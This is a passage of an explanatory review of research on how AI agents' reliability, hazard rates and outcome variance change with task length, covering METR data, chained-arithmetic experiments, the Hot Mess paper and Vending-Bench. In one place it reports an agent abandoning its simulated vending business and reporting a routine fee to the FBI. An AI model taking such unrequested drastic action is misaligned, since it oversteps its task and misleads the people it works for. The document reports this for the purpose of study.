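| Runs of the same task are independent | Runs that succeed or fail together make the hazard seem to rise |
| The spread of difficulty is the same at every task length | A change in difficulty between tasks passes for a change within them |
| Hazards in different tasks have the same shape and differ only by a constant factor | The shift no longer measures one common shape |
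| METR's formula correctly describes single-run success | The error could go in either direction |
| Scheduling, reruns and the exclusion of crashed runs do not depend on the results | The error could go in either direction |
| Choosing tasks by their number of runs does not change how difficulty varies with length | The error could go in either direction |
| The mix of task types does not distort the shift | The error could go in either direction |
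| Human times are accurate | Random errors in them would hide a rising hazard |
| The prefix assumption holds | k does not describe what happens within a task |

The paper tests whether runs are independent by comparing runs that METR started within about an hour of each other with runs from different batches. It finds no clear excess agreement within batches, but the test would detect a true excess correlation of 0.1 only 5–13% of the time. In the newer release, however, bringing a frontier model's estimate all the way to a constant hazard would take a correlation of 0.26 to 0.65, depending on the model. The paper does not correct its intervals for the large number of comparisons.

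An anonymous paper under review, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, used repeated runs from METR in a different way. Like the reanalysis, it found shapes above 1 after allowing for differences between tasks, but it relies on the same data and needs a similar assumption about task length.

### Four successes in a row

The same reasoning applies to pass^k with more runs. Alfredo Merlet Echavarría fitted curves to METR's runs for pass^4, the chance that an agent succeeds four times in a row. Averaged over models, the human time at which this chance is 50% was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary horizon in the older release and 2.39 times shorter in the newer one.

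If all tasks of a given length shared one constant hazard, requiring four successes in a row would shorten an agent's 50% horizon by a factor of 4, because four runs of a 30-minute task would carry the same risk as one run of a two-hour task. But an agent with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row on tasks of about 51 minutes, so requiring repeated success shortens the horizon less than the constant-hazard model suggests.

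In Ruiqi Zhao's model, differences between tasks do not explain this. They always raise pass^4 above the fourth power of the average success rate, but they also flatten the single-run curve, and the two effects cancel. The factor is then 4^(1/k), which is 4 for any mixture of constant hazards. The measured factors correspond to a k of about 1.6. Merlet Echavarría calls the gap a reliability gap and makes no claim about hazards within tasks.

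### A long task is not a short task continued

We can read k as a change within tasks only under the prefix assumption, which is that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps when they are the whole task. METR's data never include the same task at two lengths. METR also does not make long tasks by joining short ones. It chooses work that can't easily be split into independent pieces, and it would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task.

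A made-up example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the error rate per step is constant within every task but higher in longer tasks, perhaps because they involve larger code bases:

| Steps in the task | Error rate at every step | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 90% |
| 20 | 2% | 67% |
| 40 | 4% | 20% |

The hazard doesn't rise in any task, but it appears to rise steeply, with a k of about 2, if we treat the tasks as one process. We would then conclude that 90% of runs survive the first ten steps, 74% of those survive the next ten, and only 29% of the rest survive the following twenty.

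No statistical method can detect from final results alone that longer tasks have harder beginnings. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that if every task's chance of success would fall as the task got longer, a single survival curve can always pass through the results, so a model that satisfies the prefix assumption fits the data as well as the true model does. Some results could refute the assumption, such as a higher success rate on longer tasks than on shorter ones. But harder beginnings in longer tasks typically just make success fall faster with length, which is consistent with the assumption.

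### Testing the same steps inside a longer task

To test the assumption directly, Ruiqi Zhao built tasks in which the short version is exactly the first half of the long one. The model receives a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step, it multiplies its latest result by the next number in the first list and adds the next number in the second:

x_k = a_k · x_(k−1) + b_k

All results stay between 0 and 9, so the arithmetic does not get harder, and the program can check every step. In the first experiment, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such problems eight times at each of two lengths. With 24 steps, 697 of 800 runs (87%) got every step right. With 48 steps, 573 of 800 (72%) got the first 24 right. The model did worse on the longer version of 65 problems, better on 17 and equally well on 18.

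Three more comparisons with Qwen3-8B, on new problems, gave drops of 9.5 to 14.0 percentage points. When the task grew from 48 to 96 steps, the drop over the first 48 steps was 31.5 points for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Some of the longer runs gave no usable answer, but even if all of those had been right on the first half, the drop would have been at least 22.8 points.

With the settings that Qwen3-8B's developers recommend, the extra mistakes came late in the shared half. The first six steps were as accurate in the long version as in the short one. On steps 19 to 24, the failure rate was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it went on to step 48. Self-conditioning cannot explain this difference, because both rates include only runs that had made no mistake before step 19.

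To find the cause, the experimenter gave the models the long lists but told them to return only the first half of the values. This splits the loss of accuracy on the shared steps into three parts, in percentage points:

| Change to the task | Loss, Qwen3-8B | Loss, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the instruction to return only the first half | −3.3 (a gain) | 3.3 |
| Doubling the length of the lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
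| Asking for all the values and dropping the instruction | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

For Qwen3-8B, the estimated drop in success from longer lists was larger than the total drop, and the effect of asking for more values was too small to distinguish from zero in this experiment. For gpt-oss-20b, longer lists account for about half of the drop. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far less than the lengths at which researchers usually study long-context problems. They also led the model to write about 40% more text, so the harm may come from finding the right entry in a longer list or from keeping track of a longer chain of reasoning.

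In *On the fragility of tasks under composition*, Li and colleagues propose another explanation, that models have an implicit budget for reasoning and use less of it on each subtask when a prompt contains more subtasks. The chained calculations do not support this, since Qwen3-8B wrote more per step in the longer version (195 tokens instead of 144). When the same calculations were independent, it wrote slightly less per step, as the theory predicts, and accuracy on the first half fell by 3.6 points.

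In this task, the hazard rises within a run, at least for some problems. If the average hazard did not rise, the chance of getting 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, the success rate was about 50 percentage points below that minimum. For gpt-oss-20b, the shortfall over 96 steps was about 13 points. The comparison uses two points in the same runs, so it does not need the prefix assumption.

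Estimates based only on final results exaggerated the rise. In one comparison at temperature 1, the estimate of k was 5.2 from final results but 3.6 from progress within the runs. With the recommended settings, the estimates were 6.3 and 4.9, though that gap could be due to chance. Estimates from METR's runs could exaggerate a rise in the same way, or show one where none exists.

Qwen3-8B's error rate returned to that of a short task when it received the second half as a new task, starting from the correct value of step 24. The shorter lists could explain this, but so could the removal of the model's earlier reasoning from the context.

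These experiments show that the prefix assumption can fail, but they don't show that it fails for agents, because they cover only two open models and one kind of arithmetic puzzle, without tools or an environment that returns error messages. Subtasks also don't always get harder inside a longer task. The 20-part workflows in APIFlow-Bench succeeded more often than results on their separate parts predicted, partly because of how the benchmark graded them. It is unknown whether METR's longer tasks also begin with more files to read or longer instructions. If they do, an agent could be more likely to fail from its first command, and the k estimated from METR's runs would partly reflect the size of the starting material.

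## Whether outcome variance grows with task length

Longer tasks fail more often, but this does not settle whether their outcomes also become less predictable. People who say that variance grows with length may mean any of four quantities:

| Variance | What it compares | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variance | Success or failure in repeated runs of one task | 0.25, at a 50% success rate |
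| Between-task variance | Success probabilities of different tasks | 0.25, if half the tasks always succeed and half never do |
| Variance of a benchmark score | Overall scores in repeated runs of the whole benchmark | 0.25/N, for N independent tasks |
| Variance of a continuous result | Money earned, for example, in repeated runs of one task | No limit |

The first two add up to m(1 − m), where m is the average success rate, so the total changes only when that rate does. Comparing run-to-run variance's share of the total on shorter and longer tasks is more informative.

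An agent's benchmark score can stay nearly the same between runs even when the outcomes of individual tasks change. *ReFold* (2026), a paper on compressing agents' context, ran seven configurations twice on the same 50 tasks. In six of them, 5 to 11 tasks switched between success and failure, but the number solved changed by only one to three. In the seventh, which ran closest to its context limit, 18 tasks switched and the number solved changed by eight. Runs may become less repeatable when the context is nearly full, but one pair of runs is weak evidence for this.

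### The variance amplification factor

Khanal and colleagues measured the effect of task length directly. They built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and more than 2 hours. Ten open models attempted every task three times in each of two scaffolds, giving 23,392 completed runs.

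Their "variance amplification factor" is the variance on the two groups of longer tasks divided by the variance on the two groups of shorter ones. They expected it to be far above 1 for every model. With the simpler scaffold, it was 2.37 to 2.60 for the four strongest models but only 0.26 to 1.26 for the other six. They concluded that a high factor is a "capability signature", not a sign of instability.

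It is not obvious which variance this is. The formal definition uses the variance of success rates over tasks, while the discussion calls it run-to-run variability. With three runs per task, the variance of the measured success rates is

between-task variance + run-to-run variance / 3

so the factor mixes the two. If length does not change how the total divides between them, the factor is simply the ratio of m(1 − m) on longer tasks to m(1 − m) on shorter ones. The paper does not calculate this ratio, but it follows from the published success rates:

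| Model | Success, shorter tasks | Success, longer tasks | Ratio of m(1 − m) | Reported factor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.44 | 2.60 (1.53–5.24) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.24 | 2.49 (1.44–4.44) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.82 | 2.48 (1.46–5.26) |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.35 | 2.37 (1.59–4.16) |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 (1.07–1.54) |
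| Mistral 24B | 63.0% | 59.9% | 1.03 | 1.02 (0.87–1.20) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 1.01 | 0.98 (0.90–1.08) |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.8% | 26.6% | 0.84 | 0.71 (0.56–0.86) |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.55 | 0.42 (0.30–0.57) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.31 | 0.26 (0.15–0.41) |

All ten ratios fall within the reported intervals, so the factor mostly reflects the success rates. The success rates also explain the gap between strong and weak models. The four strongest solved more than 90% of the shorter tasks, so they had very little variance to start from.

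Khanal and colleagues advise choosing models that combine high success on long tasks with a high factor, but a high factor can be a reason to avoid a model. A model that solved 94% of tasks at every length would have a factor of 1, while one whose success rate fell from 94% to 83% as tasks got longer would have a factor of about 2.5.

Checking whether run-to-run variance grew would require calculating pass^1 − pass^2 for each group of tasks. The paper's tables contain only pass@1, but Khanal and colleagues say they have released the records of every run.

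The same arithmetic applies when the steps are identical. In the chained calculations from *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Qwen3-8B did worse on the first 24 steps when the task doubled in length, so the total variance for those steps had to rise from 0.11 to 0.20. Each problem was run eight times at each length, which also made it possible to separate run-to-run variance from differences between problems.

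The "butterfly effect" that Bjarnason and colleagues describe would suggest greater variance in longer trajectories, but they did not vary task length, so their results cannot confirm this.

### Whether success fell faster than the baseline

Khanal and colleagues also claim that success falls faster with length than the independent-error baseline predicts. They treat medium tasks as twice as long as short ones, and long tasks as four times as long. If a model solves a share p of short tasks, the baseline predicts that it will solve p² of medium tasks and p⁴ of long ones.

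They cite two models as examples. Qwen3 30B solved 22% of long tasks instead of a predicted 33%, and Mistral Nemo solved 12% of medium tasks instead of 29%. Extending their calculation to all ten models gives a different picture:

| Model | Short | Medium, predicted | Medium, observed | Long, predicted | Long, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 86% | 93% | 74% | 85% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 88% | 96% | 78% | 79% |
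| MiniMax M2.5 | 94% | 88% | 94% | 78% | 82% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95% | 90% | 90% | 81% | 79% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81% | 65% | 60% | 43% | 44% |
| Mistral 24B | 74% | 54% | 53% | 30% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 56% | 44% | 31% | 37% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 57% | 47% | 33% | 22% |
| Mistral Nemo | 54% | 29% | 12% | 8% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 6% | 9% | 0.4% | 2% |
| Average | 75.9% | 62.1% | 59.8% | 45.6% | 50.5% |

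On long tasks, eight of the ten models did better than predicted, so the two cited examples are not typical. On medium tasks, the average was about two points below the prediction. Average success rose slightly from long to very long tasks, from 50.5% to 52.1%, although the baseline predicts that it would keep falling.

This does not prove that errors become rarer as a task goes on. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which makes p⁴ too low a prediction even if the hazard is constant within every task. The fourfold ratio is also rough. It fits the software examples, where short tasks take 4 to 6 steps and long ones 15 to 25, but many long document tasks need only 4 to 8 tool calls. That may be why partial-credit scores between the shortest and longest groups fell only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing, but from 0.90 to 0.44 for software.

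Some long runs may also have failed without a wrong step, because the scaffold stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens. Small gaps in the table mean little, because the 95% intervals extend up to 10 points either way. Every observed rate is also a multiple of 1/99, which suggests that the rates for the 99 tasks count one result per task instead of three.

In an appendix, the researchers conclude that positively correlated errors make the chance of a flawless run decline faster. Their formula for the upper limit on that chance has a sign error, so the limit falls as the correlation rises. Suppose each of two steps fails 10% of the time and the failures have a covariance of 0.01. Both steps then succeed with probability 0.9² + 0.01, or 82%, which is above the 81.1% that the formula allows.

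Khanal and colleagues see further evidence of correlated errors in runs that end before completing a single subtask. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of such runs rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. A simpler explanation is that every task has three to six subtasks whatever its length, so the first subtask of a two-hour task involves more work than the first subtask of a five-minute task. The prefix assumption would be misleading here too.

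### Whether longer runs fail less consistently

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time. They divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much its results scatter around that average. The paper's main measure, "error-incoherence", is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistakes every time and 1 if all of its error comes from inconsistency.

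For coding tasks, each unit test is a separate result that either passes or fails. If a test passes with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. Over many tests, error-incoherence is the average pass rate weighted by how often each test fails, which is the chance that a test that failed in one run would pass in another.

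Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini each attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified 30 times. When the researchers grouped the tasks by the average number of actions the model took, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions for all three models, as did the share of failed tests.

Together these two results answer a question that the variance amplification factor leaves open. If every test has equal weight and m is the average pass rate, the definitions give

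error-incoherence = m × (1 − ICC)

where the ICC is now the between-test share of the total variance. If m falls and error-incoherence still rises, the ICC must have fallen. Run-to-run variance therefore made up a larger share of the total on tasks with more actions, which the lower pass rates alone would not produce.

In an invented example of such a change, an agent always passes 90% of the tests on short tasks and always fails the other 10%, so it fails the same tests on every run. On long tasks, it always passes 60% of the tests and passes each of the other 40% half the time. The pass rate falls from 90% to 80%, the run-to-run variance rises from 0 to 0.10, and error-incoherence rises from 0 to 0.5.

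A single bad edit can produce much of this variance. If an agent breaks an import that the whole package needs, nearly every test fails in that run and passes in the others. Runs with more actions presumably contain more edits, and so more chances for an error like this. The limits on messages and time had the opposite effect, because a run that reached 250 messages or one hour was assigned the test results of the unmodified code, which are the same every time.

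### Why the number of actions is a poor measure of length

The length of these runs was not set in advance. An agent that is lost keeps searching, so a high number of actions may be a result of trouble rather than its cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the similar example of a task that needs twenty operations but takes eighty because of repeated failures.

*InteractiveWorld* (2026) avoids the problem by measuring length from a reference solution. On 120 tasks in six families, the success rate was 43 percentage points lower on the longest tasks than on the shortest. But the analysis uses one result per model and task, so it cannot show how much repeated runs varied.

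Hägele and colleagues tried to control for difficulty by splitting each task's runs at the median number of actions. The longer runs had substantially higher error-incoherence, although the two halves had similar average scores. The researchers found the same pattern for reasoning length on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The forum post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* objects that the GPQA result may reflect the questions more than the models. A short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one could support any of them. The split by actions has a related weakness. An agent needs at least a few steps to finish but can continue for up to 250 messages, so the longer half probably mixes a greater variety of runs.

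The best test of whether length causes inconsistency is to set the length directly, which the researchers did on GPQA by changing the models' reasoning budgets. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, whereas models were less consistent when they happened to reason longer on their own. This suggests that unusually long reasoning is at least partly a symptom of difficulty, though a larger reasoning budget is not the same as a longer task.

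### Objections to the measure

Because error-incoherence is a ratio, it can be high even when errors are very rare. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM describes a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent even though it is almost always right. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. The objection is sound, so interpreting the coding result above requires both the ratio and the error rate.

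RobertM mainly objects to the paper's conclusions about larger models and future AI risk. He accepts that the paper could honestly have reported that incoherence increases with task length. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the paper's measure of incoherence combines at least three mechanisms with different causes and remedies.

One of the researchers replied to RobertM that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name and acknowledged that the study does not measure whether errors within a single run are correlated. A rise in error-incoherence is therefore not evidence that one mistake leads to the next.

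### Partial credit and open-ended answers

With pass-or-fail grading, the average success rate fixes the total variance. Partial credit removes this restriction. Suppose a score is the share of n subtasks that the agent completes, each with probability p and independently of the others. The variance of the score over repeated runs is

p(1 − p) / n

If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each subtask, independently of the others, the standard deviation of its score (the percentage of subtasks completed) is 18 percentage points for 5 subtasks, 9 points for 20 and 4.5 points for 80. Scores should therefore be more predictable on longer tasks. If the spread stayed the same or grew with task length, that would be evidence that the subtasks in a run are linked, for example by an early mistake that affects all of them.

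Khanal and colleagues gave every run a partial-credit score, so they had the data to test whether variance grows with task length. The average score fell from 0.81 on short tasks to 0.59 on very long ones, but they did not publish how much scores varied between runs.

Hägele and colleagues measured variance without grading answers as pass or fail in two other experiments. In one, models answered open-ended questions about AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The researchers turned each of 30 answers into a vector representing its meaning and measured the vectors' spread. Answers generally varied more on questions that led to longer reasoning. The experiment used single questions without tools, and two answers can differ in wording and still agree.

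In the other experiment, small models learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Error-incoherence rose with the number of steps. But the models ran at temperature 0 from 4,096 different starting points, so the variance was between starting points, not between repeated runs.

### Money earned in a simulated business

Open-ended simulations come closest to providing a continuous outcome over a very long task. Every run of a simulated business starts with the same amount of money, so the spread between runs has to grow at first, and how fast it grows is more informative than whether it does. In the made-up example below, runs earn an average of $10 a day in both cases. In the first case, each run's daily earnings vary at random with a standard deviation of $20. In the second, half the runs earn $20 every day and the rest earn nothing.

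| Days | Average earnings | Standard deviation, random days | Standard deviation, half the runs earn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $250 | $100 | $250 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $200 | $1,000 |
| 400 | $4,000 | $400 | $4,000 |

If earnings vary independently from day to day, good and bad days partly cancel out, so the spread in total earnings between runs grows only with the square root of time and shrinks relative to the average. But if some runs go permanently wrong, the spread grows as fast as the average.

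Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, had models run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages:

| Model | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
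| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

Only three of Sonnet's five runs increased their net worth. The average and the worst run imply a standard deviation between runs of at least about $1,580, or 70% of the average. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one successful run, while the other four failed within days without selling anything. Both results look much more like the last column of the invented example than like random good and bad days.

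Failed runs often began with the same small misunderstanding. The agent tried to restock on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived, and received an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent instead declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In Sonnet's best run, the agent tracked daily sales and worked out that weekends were busier.

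A full context does not seem to explain these failures. Sonnet's sales stopped on day 102 on average, 51 days after its context had filled up. Some runs also recovered, including one in which Gemini 2.0 Flash stopped trying for hundreds of messages before it noticed the delivery and started selling again.

Backlund and Petersson plot the standard deviation for each simulated day but do not estimate how fast it grows. The growth rate is hard to estimate from their plots because runs ended after a fixed number of messages rather than on a fixed day, so the later days include fewer runs. The models they tested also date from 2024 and early 2025.

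Khanal and colleagues tried to count derailed runs automatically. They record a "meltdown" when the variety of tools in the last five calls, measured as entropy, rises above 1.711 bits, which happens whenever those calls include at least four different tools. For DeepSeek V3, the meltdown rate increased from 4% on short tasks to 19% on very long ones. However, an agent that normally searches, reads, edits and tests would be counted as melting down, while one stuck repeating the same call would be missed because its entropy is zero. The researchers have not yet checked the measure against human labels, so the increase is not good evidence that long tasks derail more runs.

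Vending-Bench 2 is better suited to measuring the spread than the original Vending-Bench, since every run lasts a full simulated year. It is also much longer than most agent benchmarks. A slide in AI Engineer (2026) lists it at 2,000 turns and the other benchmarks at 175 or fewer. But its headline score is the average final balance of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in the competitive version in August 2026, which TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) also reports as an average.

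No one appears to have published the spread between runs for either version. If current models still vary as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, an average of five runs has a standard error of at least 30%, and many differences between neighbouring models on the leaderboard could be due to chance.
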